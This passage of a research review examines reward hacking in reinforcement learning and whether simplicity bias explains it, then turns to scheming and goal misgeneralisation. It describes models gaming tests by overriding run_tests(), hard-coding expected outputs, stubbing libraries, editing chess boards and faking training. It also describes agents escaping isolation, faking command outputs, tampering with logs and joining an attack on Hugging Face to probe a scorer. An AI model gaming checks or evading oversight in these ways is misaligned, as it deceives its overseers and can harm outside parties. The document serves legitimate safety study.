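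The GSM8K comparison also has weaknesses. Only the smaller policy's results are averages of three runs, so the fall to 1.9% may come from a single run. The researchers did not tune the strength of either penalty for the mathematics tasks, and they used a higher learning rate with gradient regularisation than with the KL penalty. A better-tuned KL penalty might narrow the gap. But tuning is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 1.9% and 67.8%, because the researchers tried both learning rates without a penalty.

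Ackermann and colleagues also count some milder failures as reward hacking. The exact rule gave up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 for formatting. Without a penalty, the smaller policy concentrated on formatting, which is easier, and solved fewer problems than with gradient regularisation. On MATH, a harder set of problems, a policy trained without a penalty got slightly worse at the hardest questions after the first 250 steps, while its accuracy on the easiest ones rose from 87.0% to 87.9%. The designers did want good formatting and correct answers to easy questions, so these policies were not exploiting a fault in the sense used here. The results do suggest that reinforcement learning tends to favour whatever reward is easiest to get, and that gradient regularisation weakens this tendency.

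### Is a flat optimum a simple one?

Flatness is linked to short descriptions because the parameters at a flat optimum don't need to be very precise. If a weight can be off by 0.1 without affecting the score, storing it takes about 6.6 fewer bits than if it can be off by only 0.001. A flat optimum also takes up more room in parameter space, so a random draw is more likely to land in it.

A policy with a short description can still be sensitive to small changes. The humanoid's linear policies have a short description compared with a neural network, yet Mania and colleagues found that small changes to the best of them could make the robot fall early. The differences in reward between neighbouring policies grew so much during training that the method had to correct for them. Without the correction, its steps would have been a thousand times larger by the 300th update than at the start. The bloated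 programs of evolutionary search are the opposite case, since they are long but small changes to them have little effect.

The exploit on GSM8K also counts against treating flatness as simplicity. "Add brackets and tags" is a much shorter instruction than any procedure for solving mathematics problems, so a preference for short descriptions should have favoured the exploit, whereas the preference for flat optima worked against it. Ackermann and colleagues provide the best evidence that a soft bias can protect a policy from reward hacking, but that bias is towards flatness. Their experiments give no reason to expect the same protection from a bias towards short descriptions, and the exploit suggests that such a bias could have made reward hacking worse.

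### Bonuses for blessings and self-praise

Other experiments examine which exploits a policy learns first. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known faults in a judge. One language model scored each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A second checked for a particular feature and added a bonus of 0.5 if it was present. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of the response itself, and a strict format. The researchers recorded the rubric score and the bonus separately, so they could see when a policy began to optimize for the bonus.

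The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with one feature at a time on two datasets. VerInstruct tests whether a model follows instructions, and HealthBench covers medical questions. They also asked the model without this training for each feature directly, 300 times, to measure how easily it could produce that feature.

| Dataset | Feature that earned the bonus | Success on request | Odds ratio early in training | Training step when hacking began |
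|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 100% | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Strict format | 66% | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 95% | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Blessings | 98.7% | Not given | Never |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 98.7% | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 100% | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 95% | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | Strict format | 66% | Not given | Never |

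The strict format was the only feature that the model often failed to produce, and it spread most slowly once hacking had begun. In the other five runs with hacking, the exploit became at least 40% more common within 100 steps. The strict format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses, and changing the size of the bonus hardly affected this. So an exploit that is hard to carry out seems to spread more slowly.

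How hard a feature is to produce doesn't explain when hacking began. Self-praise was easy to produce on request but started later than the format, and the blessings never became common in VerInstruct. Wang and colleagues point to the odds ratio in the table. They took responses from the first 60 training steps and divided the odds of finding the feature in responses that did the task well by the odds in those that did not. If 10% of the good responses praise themselves and 20% of the bad ones do, the odds ratio is 0.44. A feature with a ratio above 1 tends to appear more often in good responses, so training that rewards good work makes the feature more common even without the bonus.

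Within each dataset, hacking began earlier for features with a higher odds ratio. With only three features per dataset, chance alone would produce both orderings about once in 36 times. The starting steps are also approximate, since they depend on what counts as hacking. The researchers' range for the format runs from step 301 to step 443, which is almost as late as self-praise. The format was also the only feature that was hard to produce, so something else about it could explain its slow spread.

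Self-praise, an exploit that emerged late, did the most damage both on HealthBench and on a separate test of following instructions. On the latter, the policy that learned to praise itself scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 after training without a bonus and 27.3 with either of the other exploits. A bias that only delays exploits could therefore still allow the most harmful one to emerge later in training.

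### Predicting when an exploit takes over

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that, on coding problems, a policy's rate of hacking before training was not enough to predict when half of its responses would be hacks. Some policies that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach that point. If simple exploits came first because policies already try them occasionally, the initial rate should have predicted the timing.

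The experiments used 325 training runs with two kinds of loophole. In one, the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the solution, and the policy could write its own version of that function. In the other, the reward accepted any program that passed the few example tests shown in the prompt, so a policy could store the expected outputs. The prompt for this second loophole also asked for the "most minimalist" code, which itself encouraged short programs.

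With the second loophole, two kinds of bad program could earn full reward. Real attempts at the problem that happened to pass the examples but failed the hidden tests were fairly common at first. Programs that plainly stored the answers were much rarer, but they came to dominate. One returned 580986 for a five-by-five grid, presumably because that was the answer in the prompt, and 0 for any size without a stored answer. This resembles the look-up table in the theoretical example, which was shorter than a real sorting program when there were only three tests.

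Initial probability can't explain why the rarer exploit prevailed. A likely reason is that storing the answers works for every problem, so one habit earns reward across the whole training set, while each faulty algorithm is specific to one problem. The rule "return the outputs shown in the examples" is a very short description of a policy, even though the programs it produces all differ. Deng and colleagues did not measure description length, but they did find in their simulator that hacking on some problems makes hacking on others more likely.

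The training method also lets a rare exploit spread more easily on problems that the policy cannot yet solve. It generates a group of responses to each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In these experiments, a program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing. If all 16 programs in a group compile and only one passes, by hacking, its adjusted reward is about 3.9. If seven others also pass, with correct code, the hack's adjusted reward is only 1.

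Deng and colleagues suggest a similar reason why hacking began earlier when the easy problems came first. In that order, the hard problems came together later in training, when few correct programs were left to compete with the hacks. Hacking also began earlier when the model generated more responses per problem, since a rare exploit then has more chances to appear. If one response in 1,000 is a hack, a training step with 256 responses has about a 23% chance of including at least one, and a step with 1,024 responses has about a 64% chance.

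The simulator SimHack tracks how likely the policy is to give a correct answer, a hack or something else on each problem. It learns from a few training runs how each batch of responses shifts these probabilities. After learning from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted when hacking would take over in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training set-ups. Its median prediction was off by an average of 11.3% across the set-ups, compared with 23.5% when five real runs of each set-up were used to predict five others. Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one set-up, perhaps because hacking never took over. Without that set-up, SimHack's average error is 12.9%.

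The researchers then used SimHack to choose four new orders for the problems. In real training runs, hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders, and the policies solved slightly more problems honestly before then. The loophole, model and proxy reward were the same, so the exploits were equally simple. Simplicity may help determine which exploit prevails, but the timing depends heavily on what else the policy is learning. Most of these runs used a single loophole that the researchers had planted, and SimHack can only track kinds of hacking that people already know how to detect.

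### Exploits that need less reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) assumes that exploiting a loophole usually takes less effort than doing the task. Its method, TRACE, cuts a model's reasoning short at several points and makes the model answer immediately each time. It then plots the average proxy reward against the share of the reasoning written so far, and the area under this curve is the score. A response that could earn full reward after 10% of its reasoning scores about 0.9, and one that needs 90% scores about 0.1.

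The team trained models on mathematics and coding tasks with planted loopholes. In one mathematics task, the correct answer appeared in the prompt, disguised as a problem number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number. One coding task gave full reward to any program that contained the word "else".

Models trained with a loophole could earn the reward much earlier in their reasoning than models trained without one. But the length of the reasoning changed in much the same way in both groups, so it could not be used to detect the hacking. A model could write a page of plausible algebra, make a mistake that looked deliberate near the end and arrive at the number in the prompt. With the checker that accepted negative numbers, some models did the whole calculation and then put a minus sign in front of the answer, even though the exploit needed almost no reasoning.

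The "else" loophole was the only exploit that shortened the visible reasoning. A small model trained on it stopped writing any reasoning, so TRACE had nothing to measure. Elsewhere, TRACE detected hacking much better than a larger language model that checked the reasoning for signs of cheating. In one mathematics experiment, TRACE's F1 score, which reflects both missed hacks and false alarms, came close to a perfect 1.0, while the larger model's score levelled off near 0.7.

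These results are good evidence that a policy can hide an easy exploit behind work that looks difficult. They are weaker evidence that exploits in general are easy, because the team chose only loopholes that take little effort to exploit. TRACE would probably miss an exploit that takes as much reasoning as the task, such as working out how unfamiliar test software stores its results.

### Three senses of "simple" for a policy

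In these experiments, "easy" and "simple" can refer to at least three properties of a behaviour. The behaviour may have a short description, meaning that few bits specify it given the model's starting weights. It may need little computation to carry out. Or it may have a high initial probability, meaning that the policy already does it fairly often before training.

The theory allows a behaviour with a short description to have a low initial probability, and the blessings are an example. Qwen3-4B produced them almost every time someone asked, so a few words were enough to specify them, and writing one takes little computation. Yet they never became common in VerInstruct, probably because a model following ordinary instructions rarely writes a blessing.

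A strategy with a short description can require a lot of computation, and one with a long description can require little. A program that tries every possible answer is short but may run for years, whereas a large table of stored answers is long but quick to use. An experimenter could test which matters more to a policy by planting different bonuses in the judge. A bonus for responses whose word count is divisible by seven has a short description, but earning it reliably takes careful counting. A bonus for using any word from a long, arbitrary list requires no counting, but the policy has to learn the list. About one response in seven would earn the word-count bonus by chance, and the experimenter could choose the list so that responses initially earned the other bonus equally often. If the policy learned to earn the word-count bonus sooner, that would suggest that description length matters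 more than computation.

The distinction matters for choosing a defence. A KL penalty favours behaviours with a high initial probability, so it should help against strange exploits like the brackets and tags, but not against bad behaviour that the initial model already shows. Gradient regularisation favours flat optima, which need not be simple in any of the three senses. A limit on reasoning favours behaviours that need little computation. Christiano and colleagues had some hope that penalising computation would favour honest answers, but in the tasks used to test TRACE it would favour the exploit, because copying a number from the prompt takes less computation than solving the problem.

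## Observations of exploits in frontier language models

Developers train frontier language models, the most capable ones at any given time, on huge collections of tasks whose faults nobody has listed. Reports on these models can therefore show which exploits turn up when no researcher has planted one. But outsiders who write such reports don't control the training, and developers release only part of what they know.

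### One exploit for many tasks

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a few short exploits worked across many of the coding tasks in a training run, and that these exploits spread as training went on. One possible explanation, under the weighting model, is that simplicity across the whole training distribution may matter more than simplicity on any one task. Suppose an exploit that passes one task's tests without solving the task takes 15 bits, and an exploit that makes any set of tests report success takes 40 bits. On a single task, the 15-bit exploit has about 34 million (2²⁵) times as much weight. But a policy has to handle the whole training set, and if each of 1,000 tasks needs its own 15-bit exploit, the policy needs 15,000 bits, while the general exploit still takes 40.

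Working honestly is also a single habit, and a simple one for a model that can already program, but it earns full reward only on tasks the model can solve. A policy that works honestly and cheats when it gets stuck would pass every test. If a model starts out working honestly, learning to cheat when stuck may be a smaller change than giving up honest work altogether.

The forum post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes a case from OpenAI's training run. A model had to fix a codebase so that all its tests passed. After an error involving an external library, it replaced the library with a dummy version, then did much the same to 19 other files. The exploit repeated one idea across many files, much as a generative encoding reuses one part.

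*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found similar behaviour in smaller open models. Four base models learned about possible exploits either from the prompt or from synthetic documents about the test environment. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks then led to reward hacking in all four. Forbidding it in the prompt delayed and reduced the hacking but did not prevent it. After training, a Qwen model relied mainly on changing the configuration of the tests, while a Gemma model relied mainly on ending the program early. If simplicity determined which exploit each model adopted, the two models must have differed in what was simple for them. Chance early in training could also explain the difference in exploits.

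### Exploits that look deliberate

The forum post argues that models used to find reward hacks by accident, through random exploration, and that these hacks were usually either simple or slow to learn. Recent models often reason about how someone will evaluate them and then choose to cheat. In one experiment, models had to beat a strong chess program, and some replaced their opponent with a dummy or overwrote the board with a winning position. In another, OpenAI's o1-preview had to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model. After several failures, it copied the reference model and added random noise to the weights to simulate training.

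These exploits are deliberate, and some take several steps, but each can still be described in one sentence. They are also much simpler than beating a strong chess program or speeding up the training code. The post's examples show more planning and more knowledge of how evaluation works, but they are consistent with Lehman and colleagues' claim that loopholes are often functionally simpler than the goal.

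Later cases include longer exploits. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. Unlike the routine that returns an empty list, both exploits required the model to obtain information first.

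METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The result depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
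| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these measurements robust. Discarding the runs with detected cheating left no data for several of the long tasks, which suggests that the model tried to cheat in every run of those tasks. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, although it notes that the wording of the tasks can affect the rate.

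### When the honest route gets longer

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives a model tools and multi-step tasks. Thaman made the tasks harder to do honestly while leaving the available exploits unchanged. In one task, the model must find particular entries in a large log file, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 found a file that already contained the answers and copied them, using two calls.

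The hard version of each task used more data, tighter limits and extra checks. Successful runs without exploits took a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12 in the standard version. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
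| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Thaman concludes that models hack when an exploit is simpler than the honest solution for the search they carry out. This supports the view that the effect of a simplicity bias depends on which solution is simpler in a given task. However, honest work was also less likely to succeed on the hard tasks, and even a learner with no simplicity bias would turn to exploits more often if honest work earned less reward. In addition, the number of tool calls measures effort rather than description length.

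Some of the smallest rates are also too low to come from a simple count. Each model attempted ten instances of each family of tasks, with six steps per instance, so a single exploit would be 1.7% of the steps in a family, but Thaman reports rates of 0.3% and 0.4% for some families. The individual percentages therefore deserve little weight.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. Nine models each made three attempts at 20 tasks from large open-source projects. The real projects already contained the solutions, but Gui blocked network access and removed all later versions of the code from the test environment. Nearly every model still searched for the existing solution, usually after its honest attempt had stalled. The models searched the project's recorded history first, then the raw storage behind that history, and then the rest of the disk. The only two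 tasks on which no model searched for the solution were correcting a malformed email address and adding a file-type label.

The order of the searches suggests that models try ordinary, low-effort methods before specialised ones. None of the searches could have earned any reward, because Gui had removed the answers, so by the definition used here they were only attempted exploits. Gui interprets them as a shortcut the models learned in training environments that did leak the answer. That is plausible, but Gui did not train the models or compare training environments.

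Difficulty alone does not produce this behaviour, since Claude Opus 4.8 made no such attempts on the same tasks, apart from checking installed packages in one task where Gui considers this ordinary engineering. Gui deliberately chose tasks hard enough to trigger hacking, so the results do not measure how often it happens in everyday use.

### A short cheat that the agents set aside

The most elaborate case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent, a model working with tools, had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret code. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into in the intended way, so many agents had no honest way to succeed.

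According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Within hours they had worked out how the benchmark generated its secret codes, which gave them the answer to any task. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says this took four hours in a summary with the same title. The method was another short exploit that worked across many tasks.

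The agents did not rely on the short cheat. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the code. They spent the next few days trying to replace the target programs, tamper with records of their own actions and learn more about the scorer. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. By the end of the period METR investigated, they had not found a general way around the check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the short cheat would have worked.

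The length of this effort is therefore poor evidence against the agents preferring simple exploits. A model that plans ahead compares solutions by expected reward, and these agents expected the short cheat to score nothing. The case fits the prediction that removing the simplest exploit leads to the next simplest, except that here the agents only believed that someone had removed it. It also shows that a longer exploit can be more harmful, since the short cheat would have spoiled a benchmark, while the attempts to disguise it led to an attack on another company.

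### Two readings of the trend

The newer cases may mean that simplicity bias weakens as models become more capable. A larger model can carry out a plan with many steps, so it may have less need for short solutions. Alternatively, the bias may remain, but exploits may have become shorter to describe given what the model already knows. If a model already knows how to program and how graders work, "find out what the scorer checks and satisfy that" may add little to that knowledge, even if carrying it out takes thousands of commands.

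The two readings differ on what should happen when a short exploit and a long one earn the same reward. If the bias has weakened, capable models should use the long exploit more often than weaker models do. If the long exploit is a short step from what the model knows, capable models may still try the simpler exploit first and move on only when it fails or seems likely to fail. The evidence fits the second pattern better. Gui's models began with routine searches, and the ExploitGym agents found the universal cheat long before they tried to disguise it. Similarly, the forum post reports that o3, which had to write faster code, first copied the reference program's output and only later tampered with the timer.

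This support is only modest because the second reading can explain almost any exploit after the fact. Nobody has independently measured how short the descriptions of the exploits in these reports are in the models' own representations.

More reinforcement learning could also produce the trend even if the simplicity bias stayed the same, since stronger selection for reward can outweigh an exploit's extra length. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. The one trained mainly by reinforcement learning exploited faults in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the one trained mainly on worked examples. Their later training also differed in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either.

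Reward hacking may not increase with capability. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on tests they can see with their scores on tests they can't. Weak and strong models both did well on the visible tests. The gap between the two scores was smaller for stronger models but never disappeared. We would expect the gap to shrink if greater ability makes the intended solution easier to reach, although some of the gap in weaker models may come from flawed code rather than reward hacking.

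None of these reports varied a model's inductive bias while keeping its knowledge and training fixed. For a more direct test, an experimenter could plant two exploits with the same reward in a set of tasks, one that takes a single step and one that takes ten, then train models of several sizes and record which exploit each one learned. Repeating the test after teaching the models the ten-step method in harmless tasks would show whether familiarity made them more likely to choose the long exploit.

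### Which exploits get counted

The published rates of reward hacking measure different things, so they do not form a trend. According to the forum post, METR found attempted reward hacking in 1% to 2% of all o3's runs on two sets of tasks. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article about METR's later assessment of models inside AI companies, gives 16%, but only for successful runs on the hardest tasks. That restriction alone could account for the increase. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) likewise treats METR's earlier cases as examples from particular tests, not as estimates of how common reward hacking is.

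The available evidence is also selective. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that participating companies could redact information or withdraw without public notice. In the ExploitGym case, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but the main set of transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the message board. The proportion of cheating in those transcripts is therefore weak evidence about the agents that never found the board.

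Detection methods may catch crude exploits more often than subtle ones. Thaman flagged exploits with fixed rules, then checked 50 unflagged runs and found no exploits. But with a sample this small, up to about 6% of the unflagged runs could still contain one, close to the 6.5% that the rules detected overall. Reading a model's reasoning can miss exploits too, because 28% of the detected exploits came with no explicit rationale. Experiments with TRACE also showed that a model can hide an easy exploit behind a long calculation.

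METR faced the same difficulty with the ExploitGym agents. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked command outputs. All the fakes the investigators found were obvious small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, for much of the analysis. In its June evaluation, METR had warned that if future models misbehave less visibly, they may have learned to avoid detection.

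Short exploits can also be missed. The forum post describes an AI system that the company Sakana AI built to speed up programs for graphics processors. One of its "faster" programs did no calculation and instead reused memory in which the reference program had left the correct answer. This exploit was about as simple as returning an empty list, but Sakana AI released the results without noticing it, and outside researchers discovered it afterwards.

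## What this evidence says about the goals that training instils

An exploit is something a system does on a particular task, while people use goals to explain what it does across many tasks, including ones that training never covered. A wrong goal could therefore do harm long after a designer has repaired a faulty reward. Some writers expect training to favour unintended goals because of its inductive bias, and others think this argument fails. Both sides still need to connect the functions that a network computes to the goals that people attribute to it.

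### Why an unintended goal might be shorter

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, consider networks that search through possible plans and score them with an objective stored inside the network. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer. Training selects the network by its outputs and does not compare the stored objective with the reward. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent with the objective "reach a door" earns the same reward throughout training as one with the objective "reach something red". The two agents would behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

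The argument from simplicity has three premises: training has produced a network with a stored objective, many different objectives would score equally well in training, and training favours objectives with short descriptions. Most of these high-scoring objectives differ from the reward outside training, so Hubinger and colleagues expect that several unintended objectives will usually have shorter descriptions than any objective that matches the reward everywhere.

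Suppose 1,000 objectives fit the training data and only one is intended. If being intended has nothing to do with length, the intended objective has a one in 1,000 chance of being the shortest. That assumption is the weakest step in the argument, because designers often reward things that already have a short name. For a network that can recognise doors, "reach a door" may be at least as short as "reach something red".

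Varied training also rules out rival objectives. Hubinger and colleagues suggest using an objective's length in bits to measure how easily training reaches it, and conclude that ruling out every shorter rival gets exponentially harder as the intended objective gets longer. There are 2ⁿ − 1 strings shorter than n bits, so making the intended objective ten bits longer allows about a thousand times as many possible rivals. But the number of training situations need not grow as fast, because one maze with a blue door counts against every objective based only on redness.

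The length of a goal's description also depends on what the learner can observe. Early humans could see food and feel pain, so a short description was enough to make them care about both. They had no evidence of DNA, so caring about the spread of their genes would have required an inborn model of genetics. A language model trained on text about machine learning, by contrast, may already have a concept of its own reward.

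Hubinger and colleagues do not expect a penalty on computation to solve the problem. A network that pursues a useful proxy directly does not have to compute how the proxy leads to reward, so the penalty could favour unintended goals.

### How much a simple goal saves

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks whether training will produce schemers, models that perform well in training as a way to gain power later. A schemer could want as many paperclips as possible over all time, or staples, or happiness. A model with any of these goals would earn high reward if it expected good behaviour now to bring power later. A model that is not a schemer needs a more specific goal to earn high reward, such as collecting gold coins if that is what training rewards.

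The strict counting argument is that every high-scoring model is equally likely, so training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith doubts that the models are equally likely, because training may be more likely to produce one class of models than another. He relies on a "hazy" version, which is only that the possibility of a schemer deserves substantial weight because there are many ways to end up with one. He calls this version unprincipled and informal.

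According to the simplicity argument, training can also give a schemer a very simple goal, because there are so many to choose from. Carlsmith estimates how many parameters this could save in a model with a trillion. If the model uses 1% of its parameters to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million. But a schemer has to understand honesty too, so it can save only on the parameters that turn a concept it already has into a goal. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to point to any of them. At one parameter per bit, a schemer's goal saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the total.

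Whether a saving of 50 bits matters depends on how simplicity affects training. If simplicity helps only by freeing parameters that the model can use to earn more reward, the saving is negligible. If training favours simple models regardless of reward, as in the weighting model, each bit saved doubles a model's odds of being selected, and 50 bits multiply them by about a quadrillion. Carlsmith does not assume that training selects models in proportion to their simplicity, and none of the experiments described so far shows that it does so for goals.

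A small difference in reward can cancel even a quadrillion-to-one advantage from having a simpler goal. A schemer has to work out that behaving well will serve its goal, and keep checking whether it is time to stop. If this reasoning reduces its reward by 1%, a β of about 3,500 is enough to cancel the 50-bit advantage in the weighting model. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal.

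He also points out that if simplicity decided everything, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, if that were the simplest long-term goal. He doubts this would happen. Someone could reply that training makes the concepts it uses easier to turn into goals, but that would also make the intended goal easier to adopt.

### Counting functions that fail

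*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) applies the same reasoning to a case with a known answer. A network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so almost every function that fits the examples gets most other problems wrong. If training picked at random from the functions that fit, the network would have had almost no chance of learning to add, but networks do generalise to new problems.

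Networks can also represent functions that generalise badly. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out data. These networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Networks trained in the ordinary way scored 98.5% on new data, even though many of the bad solutions were close by in parameter space.

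Belrose and Pope conclude that counting the possible goals does not help predict which one training will find. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%. Their objection to the strict counting argument is convincing, but it does not support such a low figure. Good performance on new data of the same kind shows that training favours some functions over others, but not which one it favours when two agree on all such data. The networks that classified pictures of digits stacked on vehicles also generalised well to new pictures, though they had learned almost nothing about the vehicles.

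They offer a similar parody of the simplicity argument. They say a network that fit the training data and returned a constant everywhere else would be simpler than one that generalised. This parody is weaker, because such a network would have to represent both the training rule and where to stop using it, which usually takes a longer description than the rule alone.

Belrose and Pope also argue that known biases count against scheming. Neural networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. But language models already respond sharply to small changes in a prompt, as when adding "in French" changes nearly every word of the answer. A cue that is subtle in the text can be prominent in the model's internal representation.

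### What to count

One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay replies that a counting argument is also a simplicity argument. Suppose a program has 20 bits for storing its goal. A goal that needs 5 bits leaves 15 free, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 settings produce it. A goal that needs 12 bits leaves 8 free, so only 256 settings produce it. Counting settings therefore favours the shorter goal by 128 to 1, as a simplicity bias would. Counted in this way, more settings produce simple functions that generalise than complicated ones that don't, so the parody fails.

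The commenter adds that if a model is capable of scheming, almost any goal is compatible with good performance in training. Training could then instil even the shortest possible goal, however irrelevant to the task.

This reply fixes the logic of the counting argument, but it depends on the goal being stored separately from the rest of the network. Belrose and Pope reject this. They think a network learns many habits that different contexts trigger, and that "goal" is a label people apply to the resulting behaviour. Carlsmith also doubts that goals are always so separate, and notes that a schemer's extra reasoning might need its own parameters. If the goal isn't stored separately, the comparison between 5 bits and 12 bits has no clear meaning.

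*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a forum post, compares the dispute to a puzzle about a random line drawn across a circle. The puzzle asks how likely the line is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The chance is 1/3 if the line's two ends are chosen at random, 1/2 if its midpoint is chosen at random along a random radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is chosen at random from the whole area of the circle. Similarly, the odds of a particular goal depend on whether someone counts goals, programs or weight settings.

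A commenter objects that friendly goals would be rare under almost any reasonable way of counting. The post's author replies that, of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps very few produce legs, yet evolution produces legs readily. The evidence on the parameter-function map is at least based on counting weight settings, which training adjusts. But it gives odds on functions, and turning these into odds on goals requires a further assumption about how functions and goals are related.

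### Running right instead of collecting the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested what agents pursue when training leaves the goal ambiguous. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what the reward was for. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the right-hand end.

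The agent's failure in CoinRun resembled a shortcut in supervised learning. It was not reward hacking, because the reward was correct and the agent earned little of it in the new levels. Langosco and colleagues suggest that a proxy may be easier to learn because its features suit the network's inductive bias, or because it gives the agent more frequent feedback. They did not measure description length, so CoinRun alone cannot show that simplicity was responsible.

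Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. In this game, removing the simplest wrong goal led the agent to learn the intended one, even though many odd rules would also have fitted those levels and failed elsewhere.

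Other cases were harder to correct. In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a small region around that corner, so the corner was no longer a perfect guide. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Some of the supervised networks described earlier also relied on a simple but imperfect feature. The amount of variety needed to overcome a bias evidently depends on the task.

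In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. "Go to yellow things" and "go to lines" are about equally short in English, so a person could not have predicted the choice by comparing the lengths of the two phrases.

The CoinRun agent did not have a single consistent goal either. One part of it, the actor, chose the moves, while another, the critic, estimated how much reward would follow. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran through it in all 114 trials where it got that far. The same training had taught the actor to move right but the critic to expect reward near the wall, which fits Belrose and Pope's picture of separate learned habits better than the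 idea of one stored goal.

Later work found another way to resolve the ambiguity. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that an agent generalised to the intended goal when it kept learning in levels with the coin in new places, even though it received no information about reward there. Examples from the new setting can therefore help even without labels.

### Harmful in one subject or in all of them

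Narrow training can change a language model's broader dispositions. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions as well. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues) reports that experts surveyed before the finding was first published had not expected it.

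The change that makes a model emergently misaligned can be very small. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced it in a 14-billion-parameter model by training rank-1 adapters on nine layers. A rank-1 adapter multiplies one column of numbers by one row and adds the result to a table of weights. For a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, training learns 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. General misbehaviour therefore has a fairly short description for a model that has already learned what misbehaviour is.

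In 2026, Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared this general solution with a narrow one, in which the model gives harmful answers only on the subject of the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning produced the general solution. To get the narrow one, they had to add a KL penalty that kept the model's answers on other subjects close to its original answers. The general solution fitted the training data more efficiently, and small disturbances to the model affected it less.

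Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a simplicity bias over dispositions. "Be harmful" is shorter than "be harmful about medicine and helpful about everything else". But the model was already helpful before fine-tuning, so one could just as plausibly have predicted that adding a single exception would be the smaller change. The experiment was needed to find out which was easier for the model. It measured efficiency and stability, which are closer to flatness than to description length.

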